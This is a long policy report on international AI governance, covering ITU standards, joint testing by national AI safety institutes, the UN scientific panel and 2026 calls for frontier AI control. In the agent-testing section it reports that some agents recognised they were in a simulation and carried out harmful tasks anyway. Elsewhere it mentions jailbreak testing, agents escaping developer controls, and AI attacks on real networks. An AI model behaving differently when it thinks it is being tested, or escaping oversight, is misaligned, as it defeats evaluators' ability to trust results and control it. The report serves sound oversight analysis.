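The conference ran from 3 to 14 December 2012. Members submitted 1,275 proposals, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed*. Hamadoun Touré, the secretary-general, had said beforehand that the conference would not address internet governance and would decide by consensus. Members did discuss internet governance, and they did not reach consensus. Russia proposed that governments should have "equal rights to manage the Internet", including its names and addresses.

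The negotiators dropped the Russian article, along with a scheme that would have made companies pay to send traffic across other countries' networks. The American ambassador, Terry Kramer, still refused to sign. Kramer (2012), in *US Ambassador Kramer's Remarks on the WCIT*, gave five objections:

- The treaty might reach private internet providers and government networks as well as public telephone companies.
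- An article on unwanted bulk messages would let governments regulate content, because they would have to look at messages to decide which ones were spam.
- An article on network security made vague commitments that could also justify inspecting content.
- Several governments had tried to take control of internet names and addresses.
- A resolution attached to the treaty gave all governments "an equal role and responsibility" in internet governance.

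The resolution was not binding, and the articles on spam and security mostly asked governments to "endeavour" to act. Kramer saw few risks in the near or medium term, but worried more about what the next text might cover once members had accepted that ITU could deal with the internet at all. Fidler adds that China and Russia treated some kinds of online content as security threats, so the vague wording was not a trivial concern.

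Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 signed and 55 did not. In 1988, 112 countries had signed on the spot. China, Russia, Iran, Indonesia and many African states signed, while the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and the members of the EU refused. *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, presents this as democracies fending off authoritarian governments. The list of signatories in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) doesn't fit this account neatly, because it includes Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and South Africa but not India or Kenya.

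The American announcement probably influenced some votes. Kramer told reporters that many countries were waiting to see what the United States would do, and he named eleven that had voiced doubts after he spoke. Only one of the eleven, Egypt, signed.

Other observers thought Washington had exaggerated. Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar whom Fidler quotes, called the American claims "ridiculous" and a case of "ITU-phobia". The Internet Governance Project, an academic group, argued that the talks had actually broken down over whether one country could cut another off from shared infrastructure. Members had voted to add a right of states to access international telecommunication services to the treaty's preamble. A former senior ITU official also rejected the criticism of the treaty in Intellectual Property Watch's *Criticism Of The 2012 ITRs Not Valid, Says Former Senior ITU Official*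 (2013).

The critics read the final text more accurately. It gives ITU no power to regulate the internet, which it mentions only in the attached resolution. But the American government was also responding to two weeks of proposals, some of which would have given ITU such a role.

The split left two treaties in operation. Countries that did not join the new treaty remained under the 1988 rules, which also govern their dealings with countries that did. ITU's *The treaty signing process explained* lists the new provisions that therefore do not apply between the two groups, including those on clear prices for mobile roaming and cooperation on electronic waste. Hardly anyone had objected to these provisions, but 55 countries went without them because they were in the same document as the disputed ones.

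The union's older work continued, and its members, including the United States and China, revised the Radio Regulations in 2015, 2019 and 2023. Governments that would not trust ITU with the internet still needed it to prevent interference between their satellites.

An outvoted government was in a better position at the ITU than at Codex. The countries that lost in Dubai could decline to sign the new treaty and keep their old obligations. Europe could also refuse Codex's hormone limits, but it could not stop an exporting country from citing them at the WTO.

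### Standards for testing AI models

ITU has moved into AI without changing its treaties. It has run an annual summit, AI for Good, since 2017. A 2026 paper for its governing council divides its AI work into practical solutions, skills, and standards and policy. ITU says its authority for this work comes from resolutions that member states have already adopted.

The most relevant product is recommendation F.748.44, on benchmarking foundation models. These are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses, and they include frontier models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that allows people to compare models. The recommendation covers the choice of tests, datasets, methods and tools, and sets requirements under six headings:

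- understanding
- generation
- reasoning
- knowledge
- reliability
- robustness

Evaluators can score a model automatically or by hand. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) states that the aim is to make models comparable, so that companies can improve them and users can choose between them.

This is closer to a buyer's guide than to a safety test. None of the six headings concerns dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. A model that scores well on all six could be more dangerous as a result, since better reasoning and knowledge also help attackers. National AI safety institutes test for such dangers, including in joint exercises, but outside ITU. A second recommendation, F.748.77, approved in December 2025, adds a general framework that also covers security, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing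 AI foundation models*.

F.748.44, a model benchmark, passed quickly once it was drafted. An ITU study group agreed the text on 24 January 2025, and approval followed 51 days later, on 16 March. Members used a fast procedure meant for technical texts without policy or regulatory implications. Texts with such implications go through a slower procedure, in which ITU formally consults governments. Treating the benchmark as purely technical was reasonable in 2025, when no law depended on it. Codex residue limits also had few legal consequences until trade negotiators gave them more.

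In July 2026, ITU's Geneva summit hosted the launch of an international initiative to turn F.748.44 into a working testing system. Its backers call this global public infrastructure for AI evaluation. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the effort.

ITU launched two focus groups the same week. These are temporary groups that study a subject and pass their results to the permanent study groups, which can draft recommendations. One deals with embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines. Its leadership is Chinese, and it will next meet in Hangzhou. The other is studying how to verify the identity of AI agents. Its supporters include Huawei and China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments.

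The second group's subject, agent identity, is useful for oversight because a company that finds an unknown agent in its computers would want to know who is running it. An identity standard could help when the operator is honest, but an agent that has escaped its developer's controls or been released by a criminal might carry false identification or none.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

ITU also launched a much more prominent body that month, the AI for Good Global Commission. Its more than 40 founding members include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ITU's secretary-general, is permanent vice-chair, and ITU provides the staff.

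Despite its name, the commission has no power to make rules. Its purpose, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*, is to find "practical pathways" to more trust, responsible innovation and greater human capability. The subjects it plans to consider are broad:

- access to infrastructure and to data in many languages
- the readiness of workers
- the concentration of computing power
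- how societies should respond when AI causes unintended harm

It will not test models, receive incident reports or check what developers declare, so it isn't a narrow technical body like the Geneva seismologists' group. Its agenda is much wider, its members are mostly political and business leaders, and it has no defined technical product.

ITU modelled it on the Broadband Commission, which ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, set up in 2010 to promote internet access. The Broadband Commission set targets and published data for 15 years, yet about a quarter of the world's population remains offline. That is a harsh measure, since advocacy alone could not have connected everyone, but it suggests that such a commission can do little when governments and companies prefer to spend their money elsewhere.

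Its membership has two large gaps. The American and Chinese governments are absent, although companies from both countries take part. Civil society groups and academics are also missing, and more than 45 organisations and experts objected in an open letter, ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026). More commissioners are due to join, so these groups could be added fairly easily. The absence of the two governments matters more for frontier AI, because no recommendation about laboratories will have much effect without them.

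### A feasible route, or influence for those who attend

ITU officials make a practical case for standards. Tomas Lamanauskas, the union's deputy secretary-general, told the summit that binding global rules are essentially unachievable in the current political climate. His colleague Bilel Jamoussi called standards the most practical entry point for cooperation. Companies may also have commercial reasons to take part. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, another standards body, said that following international standards gives companies credibility and access to markets.

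The record partly supports this view. ITU members finished F.748.44 while governments agreed on little else about AI, and Chinese and European companies are working on the same problem in the group on agent identity. But agreement was easier because F.748.44 does not require a laboratory to run the tests, publish the results or hold back a model that does badly.

The other reading is that standards give influence to whoever takes part in writing them. Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American chip company Broadcom and chairs ITU's cybersecurity study group, complained that Western executives no longer know what ITU is, while their Chinese counterparts have planned and organised. Stokel-Walker argues that the people who write benchmarks decide what counts as safe, capable and trustworthy. ITU's fast procedure adds to their influence because a text can become an international standard before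 most governments have looked at it closely.

That influence is still limited. American laboratories can ignore F.748.44, and Chinese leadership of a testing project doesn't show that the tests favour Chinese models. Western companies and governments could also send more people, which would be much easier than negotiating a treaty. The advantage of having written the standard would grow if buyers or regulators began to require it. Countries without their own testing institute might require it first, because a ready-made international test would save them from building one.

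Trade law provides another route. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade already requires members to base their technical rules for goods on relevant international standards, where suitable ones exist. Lawyers could argue for years over whether a model used over the internet is a good, but a robot containing a model clearly is, so the embodied AI group's work could acquire legal weight sooner than the benchmark for foundation models.

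CEPA wants the United States and Europe to unite again at ITU's plenipotentiary conference, scheduled for November 2026, against any new attempt to extend its remit to the internet. Blocking a wider treaty there would leave F.748.44 in place, because ITU approved it under its existing powers.

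## The international network of AI safety institutes

The national institutes that test AI models compare their methods through an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Like the seismologists in Geneva, its scientists are developing measurements before their governments have agreed what to limit. Unlike the Geneva group, which included both superpowers, the network does not include China.

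### From Seoul to San Francisco

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit in Britain, as TIME recounts. Both governments wanted their own experts to evaluate the most advanced models. Other countries followed, and US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo announced a network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its founding document was a statement of intent signed in Seoul, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become members in their own right, and Kenya filled the last place in the network.

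The American institute was the first chair. The members' mission statement described "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world", and a fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Commerce lists four priorities:

- research on AI safety
- best practices for testing models
- common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results
- including more countries and sharing information

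In San Francisco the members discussed testing, risk assessment and synthetic content, such as faked images. They agreed that risk assessments should, among other things, be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, but they spent it through their own programmes, so the network did not get a budget.

### One model, three institutes, different scores

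In the weeks before the network's launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They wanted to see whether three teams could get the same result. They knew the public tests they had chosen were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American, British and Singaporean teams' scores for the same model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at first differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code and logs and found two causes: their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent. The American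 score was 96.4 per cent and the British score was 94.8 per cent, a remaining gap slightly larger than the stated margins of error.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways:

| Institute | How it prompted the model | Score out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Basic instructions and four examples | 77.5 |
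| United Kingdom | Basic instructions and no examples | 73.3 |
| United States | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

None of the three had made a mistake. A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the testers' term for the work they do to get its best performance. The right amount of elicitation depends on the purpose of the test, so the institutes did not set a single standard. They found it useful to record their choices and report the range of scores.

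### Ten languages and an automatic judge

The next exercise covered ten languages, including English, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore ran the tests on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The United States did not take part. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). A third model labelled each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and human reviewers then checked the labels.

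*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Protections were generally a little weaker outside English, but privacy protections were weaker in English than in other languages.

The automatic judge was less reliable than the scores suggest. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15 per cent of the Telugu and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named person. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged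 a breach of privacy.

Human reviewers were inconsistent too, and some changed their minds when they reread an answer. Canadian reviewers assessed the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, which made some prompts invalid as tests of malicious use. Two institutes could therefore run the same test in the same way and still disagree because their countries prohibit different things.

### Agents with tools

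In July 2025 the network published an exercise on AI agents to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The United States was absent again, though the testers used software its institute had written.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools to prevent real harm. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other. These figures probably make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete one. Some agents recognised that they were in a simulation and carried out the harmful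 task while warning against doing so in real life. Reviewers also disagreed about whether some tasks were harmful, such as sending a doctor personal data without anonymising it.

Britain led the cybersecurity work, with the EU and Australia. They tested two other models on 119 hacking tasks from two public benchmarks, changing one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely helped. Making the output more random worsened one model's results but not the other's. On the easier benchmark, each model had mixed results on roughly half the tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide.

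Some failures were the testers' fault. One task gave the agent the wrong file name, which caused four failures in ten attempts. On the easier benchmark, a search of the logs found signs of test environment faults in 40 per cent of one model's failures and 13 per cent of the other's. A more capable model might have worked around these faults, but an institute that didn't check its logs could underestimate what a model can do.

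### Why a shared threshold needs comparable measurements

Suppose governments agree that any model scoring 80 or more on a test needs extra safeguards. If the test were SQuAD2.0, Llama 3.1 would have needed them in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore. A government that wanted to protect a national company could put little effort into prompting the company's model and get a low score without falsifying anything. Other governments would struggle to tell whether it had cheated or just used a different method.

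Nuclear inspectors can set an alarm level because they know roughly how large their measurement errors are. The AI institutes know much less about theirs. On the reading test, the American institute gave a margin of error of 0.3 points, but the three institutes' scores spanned 9.4 points. The margin did not include the effect of prompt choice, which was far larger.

Making every institute use the same prompts would only partly solve this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always scoring answers in the same way. It is more flexible about prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do. Applying a threshold for dangerous abilities would require measuring each model's best performance, so institutes would have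 to show that they had tried equally hard with each one. That is much harder to check than whether they asked the same questions.

### New names and a narrower agenda

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute early in 2025. In June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a move away from regulation. The centre's main work changed little, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It still tested frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

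In the spring of 2026, the American institute's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. Chris Fall replaced him. By November the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)).

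In December 2025, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members stayed the same.

The members' joint agenda had also narrowed by 2026:

| Subject | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
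| Synthetic content | A joint research agenda | Not among the agreed points or open questions |
| Risk assessment | A commitment to a shared scientific basis | No agreement on whether tests should start from a theory of how harm would occur |
| Interpreting results | Part of one of the four priorities | Outside the guidance |
| Testing methods | A first joint exercise | Eight agreed points and a guidance document |

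In February 2026, the network's members issued the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In it, they agreed, for example, that testers should state their purpose in advance and report uncertainty. They did not agree on how much to reveal about dangerous abilities, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

The guidance document of July 2026 is narrower still. It covers tests that software can score and leaves out those that matter most for oversight: tests of agents, of whether a model's safeguards can be broken, of how a model tends to behave, and of whether it helps people do things they otherwise could not. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had suggested a more ambitious subject, the safety frameworks in which companies set out their own precautions.

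The network's joint exercises were about testing methods from the beginning, and its members have continued that work, but most of their joint work on what the results mean for safety has stopped. The guidance leaves room for later documents on subjects it does not cover, and agents are next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

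### Access by agreement

Most of the models in the joint exercises were publicly downloadable. To test an unreleased frontier model, an institute usually needs the developer's permission, and the network has no power to demand it. Developers make voluntary agreements with individual governments instead.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements, so all five companies were now giving the American government access to models before release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers frequently gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers could see what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. Experts from other US agencies could take part, but the announcement did not mention foreign institutes. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI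 models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft made a separate agreement with the British institute.

Institutes can share access when the developer and both governments want them to. The American and British institutes tested an Anthropic model together in 2024, according to *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024). Otherwise, a member without its own access agreement depends on what the others choose to share. The EU can instead use its powers under the AI Act, but the network's other members cannot.

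Voluntary access has been more reliable than one might expect. Anthropic renewed its agreement while it was fighting the US government in court, after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. But a company could still refuse a test it expected to go badly. The American institute also had no permanent legal basis as of May 2026, because Congress had not passed any of the bills that would provide one.

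### Does informality protect the network?

The network has no treaty, no secretariat of its own and no rule requiring members to take part in anything. This has probably helped it survive, because the new Trump administration had no treaty to withdraw from. The United States skipped two joint exercises and renamed its institute CAISI, then hosted the network in San Diego in December 2025, and no one had to decide whether it had broken an obligation. The administration could also treat the network as its own. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, although the institute did not take that name until seven months later.

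The same freedom lets a government remain a member while contributing very little. If the American institute stops publishing its research, the other members lose findings from the country with most of the leading laboratories, and they have no rule to invoke. The British government, itself a member, coordinates the network, so a change in its priorities could also weaken the network. Informality hasn't made it easier to bring in China, which has its own testing bodies. NIST describes American participation as partly a way to "counter authoritarian influence", so the US government would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese application.

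An informal network can develop methods well, because published methods remain useful after a government loses interest. For example, the agent exercise used American software without American participants. But oversight requires recent results on current models, and a government can withhold those without leaving the network. A treaty would not necessarily prevent this, since some members of the test-ban commission also fail to pay their dues. The commission can at least publish a list of the governments in arrears. Members of the AI network have no specific obligations to it, so it could not publish a similar list.

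## The UN scientific panel on AI and the calls for a new institution

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts summarise AI research for governments. Unlike the national institutes, the panel does not test models, and it is not allowed to tell governments what to do. In the autumn of 2026, more than twenty national leaders asked for stronger measures, including an international institution that could help verify what AI developers are doing. Their appeals have not yet produced a treaty or a new body.

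### What the panel may report

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's mandate. Its main product is an annual report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Members can add shorter thematic briefs when they think it necessary. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore report that testers disagree about how well a model can hack, but it could not recommend that governments ban models above a certain score.

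The restriction to existing research may matter more. The panel has no right to examine a model or demand data from a company, so it relies on what others have published or are willing to tell it. Members can consult outside experts informally. In September 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). These experts are not required to do so. The American testing institute had stopped publishing its research by November, which left the panel with less independent evidence about unreleased models.

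The panel must also stay out of military AI, and diplomats widened this exclusion as they drafted the resolution. In the June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the exclusion applied only to the resolution itself. The next draft, in July, extended it to the panel's activities, and the final text kept the change. The exclusion is in the preamble, which normally gives background rather than instructions, but the wording leaves the panel little room to argue that it may work on military AI.

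Military AI is hard to separate from civilian AI because the same ability to find flaws in software can help a criminal, a bank's security staff or an army. Guterres's scientific panel can presumably assess that ability as a risk to civilians, but not write a chapter on how armed forces might use it. Nor can the panel study a concern he raised in November. He called it "an extremely dangerous development" that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

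### Choosing the members

The secretary-general runs an open call for candidates, and governments can also nominate people. He then recommends one candidate for each of the 40 seats, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest throughout their terms. UN employees cannot serve. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, so American and Chinese experts can hold at most four seats between them, although frontier AI development is concentrated in those two countries. This limit prevents either country from dominating the panel but also excludes some of the people who know the most advanced models best.

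Guterres put forward the panel's first 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. He said the selection followed an independent review by ITU, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. Most members are AI experts, but the panel also includes the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

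The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent, which has some merit. The resolution required published criteria but no explanation of why these 40 people were chosen over the other candidates, and the Assembly received only 40 names for the 40 places. The reviewers were also less independent than Guterres suggested, since two were UN agencies and the third was an office in his own secretariat.

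Lovelace's fear of losing authority doesn't fit this panel well, because the panel cannot set rules or demand documents. The fear makes more sense as a warning about what might follow the panel. At the 2012 Dubai telecommunications conference, the American ambassador was similarly less worried about the treaty under discussion than about the next one.

The United States had accepted the panel's creation more quietly, and the founding resolution passed without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's records. But Washington was already wary of international statements on AI. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign a Paris summit declaration calling for inclusive, ethical and safe AI, Business Recorder reported in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

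The panel has no budget of its own. The resolution told the secretary-general to find staff support within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations. Donors' names must be public, but company money could still be awkward for a panel that assesses the industry's products.

The panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026 and its first thematic brief on 21 September. Another brief, on building AI capacity, followed on 22 November. Guterres said this brief described how countries were improving their ability to check that AI systems are safe in different languages and cultures, according to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026). The testing institutes' ten-language exercise had dealt with a similar subject, so the panel can draw on published evidence in this area.

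### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The same resolution created a separate forum for political discussion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups meet there annually for up to two days. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in 2026, alongside ITU's AI for Good summit, and the second for New York in 2027. The panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue.

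The agenda covers safe AI systems, help for countries with little computing power, social and ethical effects, compatibility between national rules, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. Frontier AI is not a separate item and has to share time with everything else.

The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. Each year two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion. The 2027 co-chairs must also consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which UN members first decided to set up the panel and the Dialogue.

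That review will take place during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue, before the first panel members finish their terms.

### Finland and Norway's call for a new institution

At the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal that cited recent cases of AI systems breaking into real computer networks.

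The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains requests to three groups:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
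- UN member states should start from the mechanisms they already have and consider setting up an international institution. It could set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together once a model passes a capability threshold.

The demand for mandatory testing is weaker than it sounds because it is addressed to companies, and no company can make testing mandatory for its competitors. The leaders who signed could propose laws requiring testing at home, but they didn't promise to.

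Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA sends its own inspectors, but the wording would also allow a much weaker institution, which could "enable" verification by approving test methods and training evaluators while national institutes did all the testing.

Convening states when a model crosses a threshold would also be difficult, because somebody would have to decide that it had crossed. In 2024, three national institutes gave the same model a reading test and got scores more than nine points apart. A government that wanted to avoid the meeting could dispute the measurement.

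The Call leaves all of this to later negotiations. It sets no thresholds and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also does not ask developers to slow down, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace days earlier. Leaving this out probably made signing easier for leaders who also want the economic benefits of AI. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave both the benefits and the cross-border risks as reasons for his support, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

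The Call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The other countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, so either one more had joined or she counted Finland twice. The Call is still open to other leaders.

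The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign at the launch. Washington and Beijing instead agreed that week to hold their own dialogue on AI. Only five of the testing network's ten members signed: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission. The signatories span several continents, but most have no leading AI laboratory to oversee. The Commission has more influence than the others because it can fine companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU.

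Despite its absence, Britain is working with Norway on AI. On 12 November, ministers from the two countries signed the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which creates no legal obligations. They agreed to explore sharing methods for testing advanced AI and making international governance more compatible. The statement does not mention the Call, but it includes cooperation on military AI, which the UN panel has to avoid.

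Some campaigners think the search for a new institution is a distraction. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and that the threat of prison or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible behaviour.

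This argument is strong for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where investigators know which company's agents were responsible. But it doesn't much help Kenya or Kazakhstan, whose courts have little power over a company in California, and it doesn't address what happens when one government suspects another of developing a dangerous model. In any case, the EU can enforce its own law while it explores a new institution.

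### The Paris Call and access to markets

President Emmanuel Macron of France organised a separate meeting on 9 November. About 50 people took part, some by video, including the leaders of Britain, Canada, Japan and five other countries. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral also took part. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Security.

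Unlike the Finnish–Norwegian appeal, it contains commitments from companies as well as requests to them. The fullest account, ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), describes the following:

- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating and managing risks, drawing on the international testing network.
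- The evaluations will concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control over AI systems.
- Signatories will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
- They will improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for this.
- Developers will disclose known capabilities, limitations and risks, allow qualified independent experts to evaluate their models, and establish ways to shut the models down.
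- Governments will plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The repository could be useful because members of the testing network have no duty to share their results. But the exception for sensitive results could leave out much of what matters. For example, a government would want to keep secret the details of a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The network's 2026 guidance also leaves out such tests, so the signatories have agreed to evaluate dangers for which the institutes have no common method yet.

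Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands were the first governments to sign, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. Britain, Japan and the United States took part in the meeting but were not among the first signatories. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he also proposed giving the commitments some force by requiring companies to agree to the Paris principles to gain access to markets. A company would be more reluctant to reject the principles if that meant losing customers in Europe. Codex's voluntary food standards similarly became much more important once a trade agreement referred to them.

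France could not easily impose this condition alone, because it is in the EU's single market and the EU already has common rules on AI. The published list of participants in Macron's meeting included no EU officials, so he may still have to persuade the institutions whose help he would need. The United States might also treat the condition as a trade barrier.

Agreeing to principles would not prove much about a company's models either. A developer could sign, keep its promises loosely and still sell its models. For the condition to improve safety, governments would have to specify which evaluations a model must pass, which would give companies much more reason to dispute the details.

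### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua. The organisers wanted common principles and methods that countries could adapt to their own systems, as Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reported. They did not intend to adopt a treaty or binding rules.

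Much of the discussion concerned countries that cannot yet test AI systems or respond when something goes wrong. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said high-income countries had about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries had six. The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. They also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, which sounds like the Finnish–Norwegian Call.

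At the summit, Guterres asked UN members to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He also phrased the request more cautiously, asking them to "begin discussions", which would not require governments to agree on anything.

According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), the framework he described would include comparable assessments, common terminology and lessons from serious incidents, and would strengthen each country's ability to test AI locally. It would not be a single set of rules for every country. Gill likewise said it should help countries develop their own ways of evaluating and managing risk. That would be closer to shared guidance than to inspection. It is less clear whether the independent overseers would review national systems, as the Financial Action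 Task Force does for money laundering, or examine companies directly, which would be much harder to negotiate.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The one-year deadline falls during the same General Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact and may decide the panel's future.

None of the initiatives so far is a treaty:

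| Initiative | What it is | What it can do now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | A UN body | Assess existing research |
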